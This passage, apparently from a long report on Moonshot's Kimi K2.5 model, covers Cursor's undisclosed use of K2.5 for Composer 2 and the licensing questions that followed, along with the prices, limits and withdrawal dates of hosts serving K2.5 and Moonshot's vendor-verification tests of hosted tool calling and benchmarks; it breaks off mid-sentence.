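Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, responded on X but later deleted the post. VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, a secondhand account, quotes part of it. Du's team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and found it "identical to our Kimi tokenizer." Du asked Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, why the company wasn't respecting the license or paying fees.

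The tokenizer test was good evidence that Composer 2 came from a Kimi model, since developers usually build their own tokenizers. It was weaker evidence about which one, because Moonshot could have used the same tokenizer for several models. Together with the identifier, though, it left little doubt.

Du's mention of fees is harder to explain, because the public license doesn't require any. Du may have meant that Cursor should have paid for a separate agreement if it didn't want to display the name, or may have misremembered the terms.

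At least one other Moonshot employee posted about this and then deleted the post. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Cursor Composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL* counted two employees who had said Cursor had no license. These posts show that some Moonshot staff believed Cursor was breaking the terms, but they are poor evidence that it was, since researchers don't necessarily know what contracts their company has signed.

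### The two companies' accounts

Cursor confirmed on March 20 that it had built Composer 2 from K2.5. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute for the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). He added that Composer 2's test results therefore differed from K2.5's. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to fix this for the next model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

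Cursor thus admitted that it had failed to disclose its use of K2.5, but not that it had breached the license. It said it had a commercial license through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

Moonshot's official account supported this the same day in a statement that Willison preserved. The company congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation." It added that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks' platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership." Moonshot didn't mention the display requirement or explain the deleted posts.

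### Cursor's revenue and the $20 million limit

Bloomberg had reported that Cursor's annualized revenue was more than $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the license's limit of $20 million a month. Silicon Canals points out that the revenue figure came from a person familiar with the business, not from audited accounts.

That weakness matters less than usual here, because Cursor would be below the limit only if the report were wrong by a factor of eight. The separate limit of 100 million monthly users probably didn't apply, since Cursor had about a million daily users.

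The more natural reading is that Cursor was using K2.5 for its editor, a product already above the limit. Composer 2 was one of the editor's main features and was sold mainly as part of it, and individual subscriptions included an allowance for using it. Cursor's best argument would have been that the relevant product was Composer 2 rather than the whole editor, because on its second day Composer 2 hadn't yet had a month of revenue. But even if only 12% of Cursor's revenue counted as Composer 2's, that would come to $20 million a month.

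### How much of Composer 2 was K2.5

Robinson's statement about compute answered the charge that Cursor had merely put its name on someone else's model. It has little bearing on Cursor's obligations under the license, which covers derivative works without setting a minimum share for the original model.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later in March, leaves little doubt that Composer 2 is a derivative work of K2.5. The two models are the same size. Cursor first trained K2.5 further on data that was mostly code. It then adjusted all the parameters using reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor.

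The report also bears out Cursor's claim that this training made a difference:

| Test | K2.5, developer's figure | K2.5, Cursor's run | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Not available | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, so it is a fair test of what Cursor wanted from the model but a poor neutral comparison. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than one point above the figure Moonshot had reported for K2.5. The gain of 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, is better evidence of improvement.

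Cursor had also considered two other Chinese models as a base, GLM-5 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 scored highest of the three on coding knowledge, at 83.2%, but DeepSeek did better on keeping track of past edits and on predicting the text of Cursor's private code. Cursor chose K2.5 for its generally strong results and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. The report doesn't list license terms among the reasons.

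### Why renting from Fireworks didn't settle the matter

Moonshot's license probably doesn't bind a host's ordinary customers, who never obtain a copy of the model. Cursor almost certainly obtained one, given how it trained Composer 2.

In reinforcement learning, one group of machines runs the current model on coding tasks and records its attempts, and another uses the results to adjust the parameters. Fireworks ran the model, and Cursor adjusted the parameters on a separate training cluster. After each step, Cursor uploaded the changes, compressed to a few gigabytes, and Fireworks' servers used them to rebuild the updated model.

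Cursor's training cluster therefore had to hold the full set of parameters. Moonshot said Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks. That may describe the contracts accurately, but it leaves out the copy of the weights on Cursor's cluster. Cursor needed permission to copy and modify the weights, under either the public license or a private agreement.

### How a private agreement could replace the license

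Moonshot can offer K2.5 to everyone under the public license and still give a particular customer different terms. Software companies have done this for decades. The database MySQL, for example, is available under a free license with conditions or a paid one without them.

Moonshot could have made such an agreement with Fireworks and let Fireworks pass the rights on to its customers. Fireworks couldn't have removed the display requirement without Moonshot's consent, and neither could NVIDIA for its compressed version.

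The terms of the agreement aren't public. It may have let Cursor leave out the name for a fee, or it may have covered only hosting and technical support. In the second case, the display requirement would still have applied, and Cursor would probably have been violating it at launch. The word "authorized" suggests that Moonshot had no remaining objection, but it doesn't show what Cursor had promised.

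It is also unclear when Moonshot gave permission. In *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, the developer deepakness interprets the episode as a misunderstanding. In this account, Cursor already had a license through Fireworks, but Moonshot's researchers didn't know and deleted their posts once Cursor explained. Others guessed that Cursor had paid Moonshot only after the posts spread.

The first explanation seems more likely because Fireworks had worked on the training before the launch. But Fireworks could have been selling its services under the public license then, and Moonshot could have given its approval later. Two companies could also have settled a question like this in a day if both wanted to.

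Congress has asked for documents that could answer this question. In their letter of April 29, the House committees on homeland security and on China requested Cursor's communications with Moonshot and Fireworks about licensing and commercial terms, and its internal discussions of whether and when to tell customers where the model came from. The committees were investigating the national security risks of Chinese models in American software, not compliance with Moonshot's license. They gave Cursor until May 13 to reply. The wider investigation was still going on at the end of July, when Quartz (2026) reported a letter to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Kimi K2.6.

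### How Cursor credited K2.5 afterward

Cursor was much more open about K2.5 after March 20. It named and cited the model in its technical report, and its researcher Sasha Rush thanked the K2.5 team and Fireworks in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a blog post about the report. Cursor also added a link to the report to its original launch post, but still didn't mention Kimi in the post itself.

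Cursor kept Sanger's promise about the next model. When it released Composer 2.5 on May 18, it wrote in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model used the same starting point as Composer 2, "Moonshot's Kimi K2.5." The announcement on Cursor's user forum listed the same credit among its main points.

In December 2026, after Moonshot had ended its own K2.5 service, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still named K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5. A banner on the page announced that Cursor had become Grok Build. The page put Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, up from about three-quarters for Composer 2. If both figures count compute in the same way, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model, and nearly six times as much on Composer 2.5.

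These credits are on web pages, but the public license requires the name in the product's user interface. A developer could have picked "Composer 2.5" from the editor's menu without seeing any of them. Either the private agreement allowed this, or Moonshot accepted less than the license requires, or the name also appeared somewhere in the editor. On the day Composer 2.5 came out, Digital Applied (2026) called the attribution question "publicly unresolved," and the later credits don't resolve it.

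Cursor may not need K2.5 much longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, under a partnership that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. A model trained from scratch would not fall under Moonshot's license.

### Enforcement by publicity

One commenter in the *Cursor Composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL* thread thought Moonshot's employees should have kept quiet and let their license be "enforced by the Internet." The phrase is a fair description of what happened, since an outsider identified the model, others pointed to the license, and Cursor publicly named K2.5 within about a day. Moonshot didn't have to sue, and there is no sign that it threatened to.

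This kind of enforcement depends on someone finding out. Cursor left a readable model name in traffic that it had previously protected, and it had enough users for the discovery to attract attention. A less prominent company that renamed the model and kept its traffic private could have used K2.5 for much longer without anyone noticing. The tokenizer test could also identify such a company, but only if someone already suspects it.

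The episode also leaves the license's meaning unsettled, because no court has interpreted the display requirement and the companies haven't published a settlement. Moonshot never said officially whether the relevant product was Composer 2 or the whole editor, or whether a credit in a blog post was enough. Its reaction may not be a good guide to other cases, because it had good reason to be friendly to a prominent American customer it could advertise. A direct competitor that hid its use of K2.5 and had no agreement might get a very different response.

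## Other companies' hosting and the end of the official API

Many companies hosted K2.5, including Fireworks AI, which supplied it to Cursor. Several dropped the model months before Moonshot did, but at least two were still offering it in late 2026.

### Kinds of host

Fireworks, Baseten and DeepInfra specialize in running other organizations' models. Fireworks was quick to add K2.5. Its *Kimi K2.5* gives a creation date of January 27, the day of the release.

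Hosting companies usually sell access to a model in two ways. In a serverless service, many customers share machines and pay per token. In a dedicated deployment, one customer rents GPUs that run only its model and pays for them even when they are idle. A dedicated deployment costs far more for light use, but some hosts kept offering it for K2.5 after closing their serverless service.

Cloud platforms such as Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock, Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio and Cloudflare's Workers AI sell models alongside storage, databases and other computing services. Their main attraction is that a company already using the platform can often add a model without taking on a new supplier. Cloudflare added K2.5 on March 19, the first open model of its size on the platform, according to Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.5 now available on Workers AI* (2026). Customers could also queue large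 jobs, such as scanning a codebase, which usually ran within five minutes in Cloudflare's internal tests.

NVIDIA offered a trial of K2.5 on its website, where visitors could upload a picture and ask questions about it. The trial terms allowed them to test the model but not to build a product on it.

OpenRouter passes each request to a host instead of running the model itself, and tries another host if the first returns an error. On September 21, 2026, OpenRouter's *Kimi K2.5* listed availability over the previous 24 hours as 99.92%, compared with 98.62% without this switching. Over a full day, that means about 1 minute of failed service instead of 20.

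The drawback is that identical requests can go to different hosts unless the customer chooses one. Typical speeds among the hosts on OpenRouter that day ranged from 9 to 48 tokens per second, so the same program could noticeably speed up or slow down from one request to the next.

### Prices and limits

The prices below are per million tokens of new input, cached input and output, in that order. Most come from the sellers' own pages, including Fireworks AI's *Serverless Pricing*, SiliconFlow's *Kimi K2.5*, Alibaba's *Kimi K2.5* and Alibaba Cloud's *kimi/kimi-k2.5*. On Microsoft's blog, *Kimi-K2.5 Now in Microsoft Foundry* (RashaudSavage, 2026) gives the price of the version Microsoft ran, and *Announcing Fireworks AI on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026) gives the price of the version Fireworks ran. DeepInfra's price comes from OpenRouter, and Amazon's from a price tracker, CloudPrice's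 *Kimi K2.5*.

| Service | Date of price | Price | Context window | Images | Whose data terms apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | May 2026 | $0.60 / $0.10 / $3.00 | 262K | Yes | Fireworks |
| DeepInfra | September 2026 | $0.45 / $0.07 / $2.25 | 256K | Probably | DeepInfra |
| SiliconFlow | April 2026 | $0.23 / $0.07 / $3.00 | 262K | Yes | SiliconFlow |
| Microsoft Foundry, direct | February 2026 | $0.60 / none listed / $3.00 | 262K | Yes | Microsoft |
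| Microsoft Foundry, through Fireworks | March 2026 | $0.66 / $0.11 / $3.30 | 262K | Not listed | Microsoft and Fireworks |
| Amazon Bedrock | June 2026 | $0.60 / none listed / $3.00 | 256K | Yes, up to 3 MB | Amazon |
| Alibaba, own service | December 2026 | ¥4 / ¥0.80 / ¥21 | 262K | Yes, and video | Alibaba |
| Alibaba, through Moonshot | Undated | ¥4 / ¥0.70 / ¥21 | 262K | Yes, and video | Unclear |

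256K and 262K describe the same context window. In the table, a host's own terms are assumed to have applied if it listed no special arrangement for data, because the customer's contract was with the host. DeepInfra mostly reproduced Moonshot's model card. The card shows that K2.5 can read images, but it is weaker evidence that DeepInfra's service accepted them.

Fireworks charged exactly what Moonshot did, and Microsoft added 10% to each Fireworks price. Alibaba charged almost the same as Moonshot, at about $0.57 for input and $3.01 for output in CloudPrice's conversion. Fireworks' model page gave two sets of prices that didn't match its price list. The list is more credible because Microsoft's prices are exactly 10% above it.

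The price of cached input often mattered more than the prices of new input and output, which hosts advertised most prominently. A 20-call coding session that cost $0.24 on Moonshot's API would have cost about $0.18 at DeepInfra. Another host on OpenRouter charged less than Moonshot for new input ($0.49) and output ($2.50) but twice as much for cached input, so the same session would have cost $0.35 there.

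Without a discount for cached input, the session would have cost $0.89 on Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's direct version, if neither had a discount beyond its listed prices. One customer replied to RashaudSavage that Microsoft needed to add prompt caching to make models like this useful for production work.

Alibaba offered a second kind of caching, in which customers paid ¥5 per million tokens to store a prompt and ¥0.40 each time a request reused it. This became cheaper than automatic caching from the third reuse. According to CloudPrice, Amazon charged half its standard price for work that could wait and 75% more than standard for priority work.

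Amazon's *Kimi K2.5* lists a maximum output of 16K tokens, and Alibaba's own service capped it at 16,384. K2.5 used an average of 25,000 tokens per AIME 2025 math problem, so neither service could have finished a typical one if these limits included reasoning, as Moonshot's apparently did.

Microsoft's Fireworks version also limited each customer to 250,000 or 25,000 tokens per minute, depending on subscription type. Even the higher limit was less than one full context window.

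### One model name, different services

Alibaba had two listings for K2.5 with almost identical names. It ran `kimi-k2.5` itself, while Moonshot ran `kimi/kimi-k2.5`. The extra "kimi/" changed a good deal:

| Feature | `kimi-k2.5` | `kimi/kimi-k2.5` |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the model | Alibaba | Moonshot |
| Locations | Beijing, Tokyo, Frankfurt, Virginia | Beijing |
| Maximum output | 16,384 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
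| Tokens per minute | 1 million | 3 million |
| Structured outputs | No | Yes |
| Continuing a reply the developer has begun | No | Yes |

A program could therefore work with one listing and fail with the other. Moonshot's closure of the official K2.5 API in August should also have ended `kimi/kimi-k2.5` without affecting the version Alibaba ran. Alibaba's version accepts video, so the closure didn't end all API access to K2.5's video input.

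The biggest difference on Microsoft Foundry was who received the customer's data. Microsoft promises that the models it sells directly run in its own environment and that their developers can't see the prompts or replies, so Moonshot would not have received what customers typed into the version of K2.5 that Microsoft sold directly. But Microsoft offered that version as a preview, and it warns that previews may have different privacy practices.

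For the other version, Microsoft's *Kimi K2.5* explains that Microsoft shares data with Fireworks and that different compliance rules apply. Microsoft's later terms for K2.6, in *FW-Kimi-K2.6*, call the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and state that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems. A hospital that had approved Microsoft as a supplier would also have needed to check Fireworks.

The Fireworks version also listed only text as an input format, although the same page promoted K2.5's image understanding. Microsoft's direct listing included both text and images. A customer who chose by model name alone could have got a version without image input.

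Cloudflare offered Kimi K2.5 under two names that differed only by a prefix. It ran `@cf/moonshotai/kimi-k2.5` itself, with a context window of 256,000 tokens. Cloudflare's *Kimi K2.5* lists `moonshotai/kimi-k2.5` with a limit of 128,000 tokens and the label "Proxied," which normally means that Cloudflare passes requests to another company. Cloudflare doesn't name that company in the listing.

Hosts could also store the weights in different formats. Moonshot published most of K2.5's parameters in the four-bit INT4 format, but SiliconFlow listed its version as FP8, an eight-bit format. Converting the weights to eight bits doesn't make the model better, because it can't add detail that the four-bit weights lack.

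### How the services ended

Hosts began withdrawing K2.5 about a month after K2.6 came out. Most entries below come from advance notices, so they show what each company planned.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Result for requests to K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| May 30 | Cloudflare | Redirected to K2.6 at a higher price |
| June 22 | Nebius | No longer available on the serverless service |
| July 1 | Microsoft, through Fireworks | Retirement date |
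| July 15 | Heroku | Error 410 after this date |
| July 24 | Baseten | Error from 5 p.m. Pacific time |
| August 31 | CloudBase | Switched to K2.6 at K2.6's price |
| August 31 | Moonshot | Error 404 from 16:00 |

Cloudflare had offered its version for only ten weeks. It first set the change for May 10, then postponed it by 20 days, according to its notice *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI*. The notice covers only the version Cloudflare ran itself, not the one it proxied.

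Cloudflare told customers to check the new price but didn't include it in the notice. Fireworks' May price list gives an idea of the difference. It listed K2.6 at $0.95 for new input, $0.16 for cached input and $4.00 for output. At those prices, the 20-call session would have cost $0.37, about 53% more than with K2.5.

By contrast, Nebius, another specialist host, doesn't redirect requests for models it has removed, according to its *Model Deprecations*, so customers had to choose a replacement themselves. The removal didn't affect dedicated deployments.

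Heroku, a platform for running web applications, added a deprecation notice to the model's responses for a month starting June 15 (Heroku, 2026). Requests still worked during that time, and the notice appeared in the header, the part of a response that carries technical information. Heroku recommended OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120b as the replacement.

Baseten announced that it was dropping K2.5 in *Model API Deprecation (GLM 5.1, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron Super 120B)*. It did so because it prefers to offer the strongest models and removes older ones when better alternatives appear. It probably also had a financial reason. A model as large as K2.5 needs a whole server even if only a few customers use it, so a host can earn more by giving that server to a more popular model.

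When Baseten removed Kimi K2 0905 and K2 Thinking on March 6, it advised customers to move to K2.5, according to its *Model API deprecation (Kimi K2 0905, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2)*. Customers who followed that advice had to move again 20 weeks later.

Moonshot AI wrote that it had retired K2.5 "across all platforms." This must mean its own platforms, because other companies continued to offer the model. But CloudBase, Tencent's platform for building apps, withdrew K2.5 the same day as Moonshot, according to its *Notice on the Offline of Kimi-K2.5 Model*. The matching date suggests that CloudBase relied on Moonshot's service, though it may just have chosen to follow Moonshot's date.

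Moonshot AI also plans to retire the models that replaced K2.5 (K2.6, K2.7 Code and a faster K2.7 Code) by the end of December 2026. It still offers them, but closed them to newly registered customers on October 31. A customer who moved from K2.5 to K2.6 in August, rather than to K3 as Moonshot had recommended, would have to move again after about four months. Fireworks now offers K2.6 only through dedicated deployment, not per token.

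### Where K2.5 is still available

Alibaba and Amazon are the best-documented paid hosts of K2.5. On December 2, 2026, Alibaba still listed its own K2.5 service in Beijing, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia.

Amazon listed K2.5 as "Active" on November 11, with an end date no earlier than January 27, 2027. It also promises to keep models in a legacy stage for at least six months before removing them. K2.5 hadn't entered that stage by November 11, so it should remain available on Amazon until at least mid-May 2027 if Amazon follows this policy.

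Amazon offered K2.5 in 13 regions, including Stockholm, São Paulo and Mumbai, and processed each request in the region the customer chose, which is useful for companies that must keep data in a particular place. Amazon also describes access through Bedrock as access through "Certified Inference Partners," a term from Moonshot's K3 license, which exempts customers of such partners from displaying the model's name. K2.5's license has no such exemption, so a large customer may be exempt only if Amazon has a separate agreement with Moonshot.

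Microsoft's direct version is probably still available as well. In June, Microsoft scheduled its retirement for January 26, 2027, almost seven months after the Fireworks version's. This is weaker evidence than a current listing because the schedule can change.

Three weeks after Moonshot closed its API, eight hosts were still serving K2.5 through OpenRouter: SiliconFlow, DeepInfra, AtlasCloud, DigitalOcean, Venice, NovitaAI, Amazon Bedrock and Phala. The cheapest charged 25% less than Moonshot had. Some of the smaller hosts may have dropped the model since September.

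When Baseten closed its serverless version of K2.5, it invited customers to ask about a dedicated deployment of the old weights. Microsoft planned to let customers keep using Fireworks models after the models were retired if they bought provisioned throughput, a reserved amount of computing capacity. The smallest reservation for K2.5 was 800 units, which could process about 424,000 input tokens per minute. That suits a large business much better than someone with a few hundred documents.

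### What the changes mean for a business

With a redirect, a shop's customer service program would still answer questions on May 31 even if nobody at the shop had read Cloudflare's notice. But the shop would be paying for a model it hadn't tested. K2.6 might write longer replies or use a tool differently, and the shop might first learn of the change from a customer complaint or a larger bill.

The shop could try to detect a redirect by checking the model name that many APIs include with each reply, but a host can return the name the customer requested instead of the name of the model that answered. A more reliable check is to run the same test questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers' length, cost or accuracy.

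A shutdown causes more immediate trouble but is easier to diagnose. The program gets an error instead of an answer, so someone has to choose a replacement. Heroku returns error 410, which means "permanently gone," while Moonshot returns 404, "not found," which a misspelled model name could also cause.

Many companies write software that automatically switches to a second model when the first one fails. If the first model is shut down, this software can redirect requests without anyone at the company noticing. The company at least chooses the second model, but it still needs an alert when the switch happens.

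Because K2.5's weights remain available after the official API ends, a business has more choices than it would with a closed model. It can move to another host and keep the same underlying model, or run the weights itself if it can afford the server. Neither option prevents the initial interruption, so a company that depends on K2.5 should set up a backup in advance.

Because the weights are available, a company that retrained K2.5 on its own documents and kept the resulting parameters can also run that version elsewhere. Microsoft's Fireworks service, for example, let customers upload their own retrained versions of K2.5. If the company moved to K2.6, it would have to train and test again, because its changes to K2.5's parameters wouldn't necessarily work on the new model.

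### What they mean for repeating an experiment

A redirect can be worse for a researcher than a shutdown, because the code keeps running but on a different model. Suppose someone used Cloudflare's K2.5 to classify 1,000 news articles in April, then ran the same code in June to check the results. Cloudflare would have sent the June requests to K2.6. If the researcher had also changed the instructions, they might credit that change for an improvement that came from the new model.

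At Baseten, the same attempt in August would have given the researcher an error instead of a misleading second result.

A host can also disrupt an experiment without changing the model's name. On April 23, a user reported on Amazon's support forum that K2.5 in Amazon's Virginia region was returning only exclamation marks, though it had worked earlier that day (*AWS Support*, 2026). K2 Thinking had the same problem, which suggests a fault in the service rather than in K2.5's weights. This is one user's account, but it shows why researchers should record the time and place of each test as well as the model's name.

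Downloading the weights removes most of this uncertainty, because a researcher can keep the exact files (595 GB) and run the test again years later on a suitable server rented for a day.

To repeat a test exactly, a researcher needs to keep the same prompts, inference engine version and chat template, and record the settings. Moonshot changed the template two days after the release, so a test with the original file may give different answers from one with the corrected file. Even a faithful repetition should match the original's average score over many runs but may not match every answer, because answers vary randomly at Moonshot's recommended temperatures.

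Running the weights doesn't reproduce everything about the official API. The weights don't include Moonshot's content filter, so researchers can't use them to measure how often its service refused dangerous requests. Researchers also can't repeat experiments that used Moonshot's web search tool, because the software and the search results both affected the answers.

Agent Swarm is even harder to recreate without Moonshot's server software. A researcher could build a similar system and test the general idea, but would have difficulty telling whether a difference from Moonshot's results came from K2.5, the new software or changes to the websites the agents searched.

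## Tests of whether hosts ran the model correctly

Two hosts can load the same K2.5 weights and still return answers of different quality, because each host also chooses the sampling settings, prepares the input text and images, and turns the raw output into a reply. A customer can easily mistake a fault in any of these steps for a weakness in K2.5.

### Why identical weights give different results

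After K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, users often reported benchmark scores that didn't match Moonshot's. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these mismatches to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot therefore set fixed values for temperature and `top_p` on its own API, but other hosts could still let customers change them.

Settings didn't fully explain the differences in results between hosts. Moonshot found a large gap between its own API and another company's on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread.

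Some hosts change the format of the weights. Baseten, for example, served K2.5 in NVFP4. NVIDIA tested such a conversion and found no clear loss, but heavier compression can do more damage, especially in long reasoning.

The host's software also prepares images for the vision encoder by resizing them and converting their pixels into numbers. If it shrinks a scanned invoice too much, K2.5 may misread the total but still answer text questions normally.

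Errors can also come from the KV cache, where the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. If a bug overwrites some of these results, the model generates the rest of its answer from corrupted data. A short answer may still be correct, so a quick test can miss the bug.

Tool calls depend on a parser, which finds the call in the model's raw output and converts it into the format the customer's program expects. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) lists failures in which the raw text of a call appeared in the answer, or the final answer ended up in the reasoning field.

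### A case in which most tool calls failed

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran K2-0905, an earlier Kimi model, on the vLLM engine. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API had made 1,286 usable tool calls. The developer's copy made 218.

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker for the start of the model's reply. K2's chat template normally adds this marker at the end of the prompt. vLLM dropped the setting that adds it because the model's code didn't list the setting by name, and vLLM ignores unlisted settings for security reasons. Without the marker, K2 often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.

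vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as a piece of code. And its parser rejected calls whose ID had the wrong form, such as `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`. K2 sometimes copied the wrong form from earlier messages. Moonshot's API avoided this problem by renaming old IDs before the model processed them.

After Moonshot corrected its files, usable calls rose to 1,007, but 318 still failed. In some of the failed calls, K2 had called a tool that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's API prevented this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of any tool missing from the request. The Enforcer wasn't part of the download, so even a host with exact copies of the weights had to build something similar to match the official API.

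### The K2 Vendor Verifier

Moonshot published its first checker in 2025. As Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains, the test sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with the official API's. Its main measure is the F1 score, which shows how closely the host matches the official API in deciding when to call a tool:

precision = requests where both called a tool ÷ requests where the host did

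recall = requests where both called a tool ÷ requests where the official API did

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that out of 100 requests, the official API calls a tool on 40, the host calls one on 35, and both do on 30. Precision is 30 ÷ 35, or 86%, and recall is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The F1 score is 80%. The 55 requests on which neither calls a tool don't affect the score.

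An F1 of 80% would be a good result, because the model chooses tokens partly at random and even the official API's results varied between runs. Repeated official runs averaged 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2-0905, and Moonshot accepted scores above 73% and 80% respectively.

The checker also measures schema accuracy, the share of a host's tool calls that follow the required format. For example, if an order lookup needs an order number, a call without one fails this check.

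Moonshot's published results date from November 15, 2025, before K2.5 existed. These are the figures for six hosts:

| Host | K2-0905, F1 | K2-0905, schema accuracy | K2 Thinking, F1 | K2 Thinking, schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | Pass | 99.8% | Pass | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 100% | Pass | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | Pass | 100% | 72.2%, just below the limit | 96.5% |
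| AtlasCloud | Pass | 72.4% | Pass | 95.7% |
| Chutes | Pass | 96.7% | 68.1%, below the limit | 83.1% |

Hosts that did well with one Kimi model did not always do well with the next. DeepInfra formatted every K2-0905 call correctly but got about one in eight wrong with K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud improved sharply. This table is therefore a poor basis for choosing a K2.5 host.

K2 Thinking had an unusual problem when hosted by Chutes, which was that it called tools too often. It called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 through the official API. The F1 score implies that the two overlapped on about 1,900 requests, so the model on Chutes made nearly all the expected calls and roughly 1,700 unnecessary ones. In an agent, the extra calls would waste time and money.

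AtlasCloud's 72.4% for K2-0905 is close to what Moonshot measured for the engines themselves, 76% for vLLM and 73% for SGLang. AtlasCloud probably ran a standard engine without an equivalent of the Enforcer.

### The six parts of the Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built a broader test suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier (KVV), because testing tool calls reveals little about how a host handles images or long answers. It referred K2.5 users to KVV in January 2026 and described the suite in more detail when it released K2.6 in April.

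| Part | What it tests | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Verification | Whether the API enforces the required settings | Wrong or adjustable sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | A basic failure in image handling |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of image | Errors in image preprocessing |
| AIME 2025 | Math problems that need long reasoning | KV cache bugs and losses from compression |
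| K2VV ToolCall | When and how the model calls tools | Missed, unnecessary or malformed calls |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing bugs in real software projects | Faults that appear during long agent tasks |

A host must pass Pre-Verification before running the benchmarks. OCRBench is the first benchmark because it takes about five minutes and can reveal a badly broken setup before the host spends hours on the others.

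The full sequence took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each. A customer can test a host without owning GPUs but has to pay for the tokens. KVV runs the 30 AIME problems 32 times, for a total of 960 answers. At K2.5's average of 25,000 tokens per problem and Moonshot's old price, that part alone would cost about $72.

The test has to be repeated because each answer in a single run of 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. A host could seem worse than Moonshot just because K2.5 made one mistake by chance.

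Moonshot's KVV reference scores are 91.0 for OCRBench, 98.4 for AIME 2025 and 78.8 for MMMU Pro Vision. The table doesn't name the model, but it is almost certainly K2.6, because Moonshot announces KVV's release alongside K2.6 in the accompanying text and the AIME score is too high for K2.5. Moonshot's published K2.5 scores on the same tests, which NVIDIA reproduces, are 92.3, 96.1 and 78.5. A K2.5 host that scored 96 on AIME 2025 could therefore be running the model correctly and still appear to fall short of the KVV reference.

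### Fireworks' work on K2.5

Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* is the most detailed account of a host's testing of K2.5. Fireworks found that the model occasionally generated the token that ends a reply while it was still reasoning about a tool call, so the customer received a fragment and no call. Fireworks says this happened about 1% of the time on some requests under load. It fixed the problem by blocking that token until the reasoning was complete, as Moonshot's API already did.

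Other faults came from customers' software. Some programs sent old messages back with an empty reasoning field, which made the template put the word "none" into the prompt. K2.5 sometimes responded to this word, and its tool calls became less reliable. Fireworks now removes the empty field before applying the template.

On launch day, Fireworks' overloaded service returned empty replies with HTTP code 200 (success) instead of 429 (too many requests). Many programs retry after a 429 but not after a 200, so customers lost answers without seeing an error. An accuracy test run when traffic was low would not have detected this problem.

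Fireworks reports that it matched the official API on KVV. Tabbit's *Fireworks' Quality Comparison of the Official Kimi K2.5 API and Deployment Stack*, a secondhand page edited on September 20, 2026, reproduces Fireworks' score tables. Tabbit could not recheck the original, so the figures should be read with some caution.

| Test | Moonshot's published score | Official API, Fireworks' run | Fireworks |
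|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| K2VV ToolCall, F1 | 84.0 | Not listed | 83.9 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | 77.4 | Not listed | 77.9 |
| OCRBench | 91.0 | Not listed | 91.7 |
| SWE-Bench | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.8 |

The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. On AIME, Fireworks scored 0.7 points lower than the official API did when Fireworks tested it, a gap of about 7 answers out of 960 if Fireworks used KVV's standard number of runs. The OCRBench reference score is 91.0, the same score Moonshot later published with K2.6. Moonshot may have reused the figure, or the two models may have scored the same.

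Fireworks was testing a service it sells, and no outsider has published a repeat of these runs. Fireworks also lets customers override the recommended sampling settings, which seems to conflict with Pre-Verification. The difference doesn't affect customers who keep the defaults. In this case, Moonshot uses its test to enforce a policy about customer choice as well as to check that the model works.

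A more important gap for K2.5's use as a reasoning agent is that KVV tested its tool calls only with thinking off. Fireworks saw "ongoing instability" when customers combined thinking with tool calls. It attributed the instability to the model, an explanation that favors Fireworks as the host. While the official API was still running, it could have helped settle whether the model was the cause.

### Independent measurements

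The best outside evidence on K2.5 comes from *Forty Questions* (2026), for which Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech tested 96 services on OpenRouter, covering 13 open models, on October 2, 2026. Each service gave one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a bird", answering each request four times. Parikh compared these answers with those previously collected from 94 models.

Each known model received a score:

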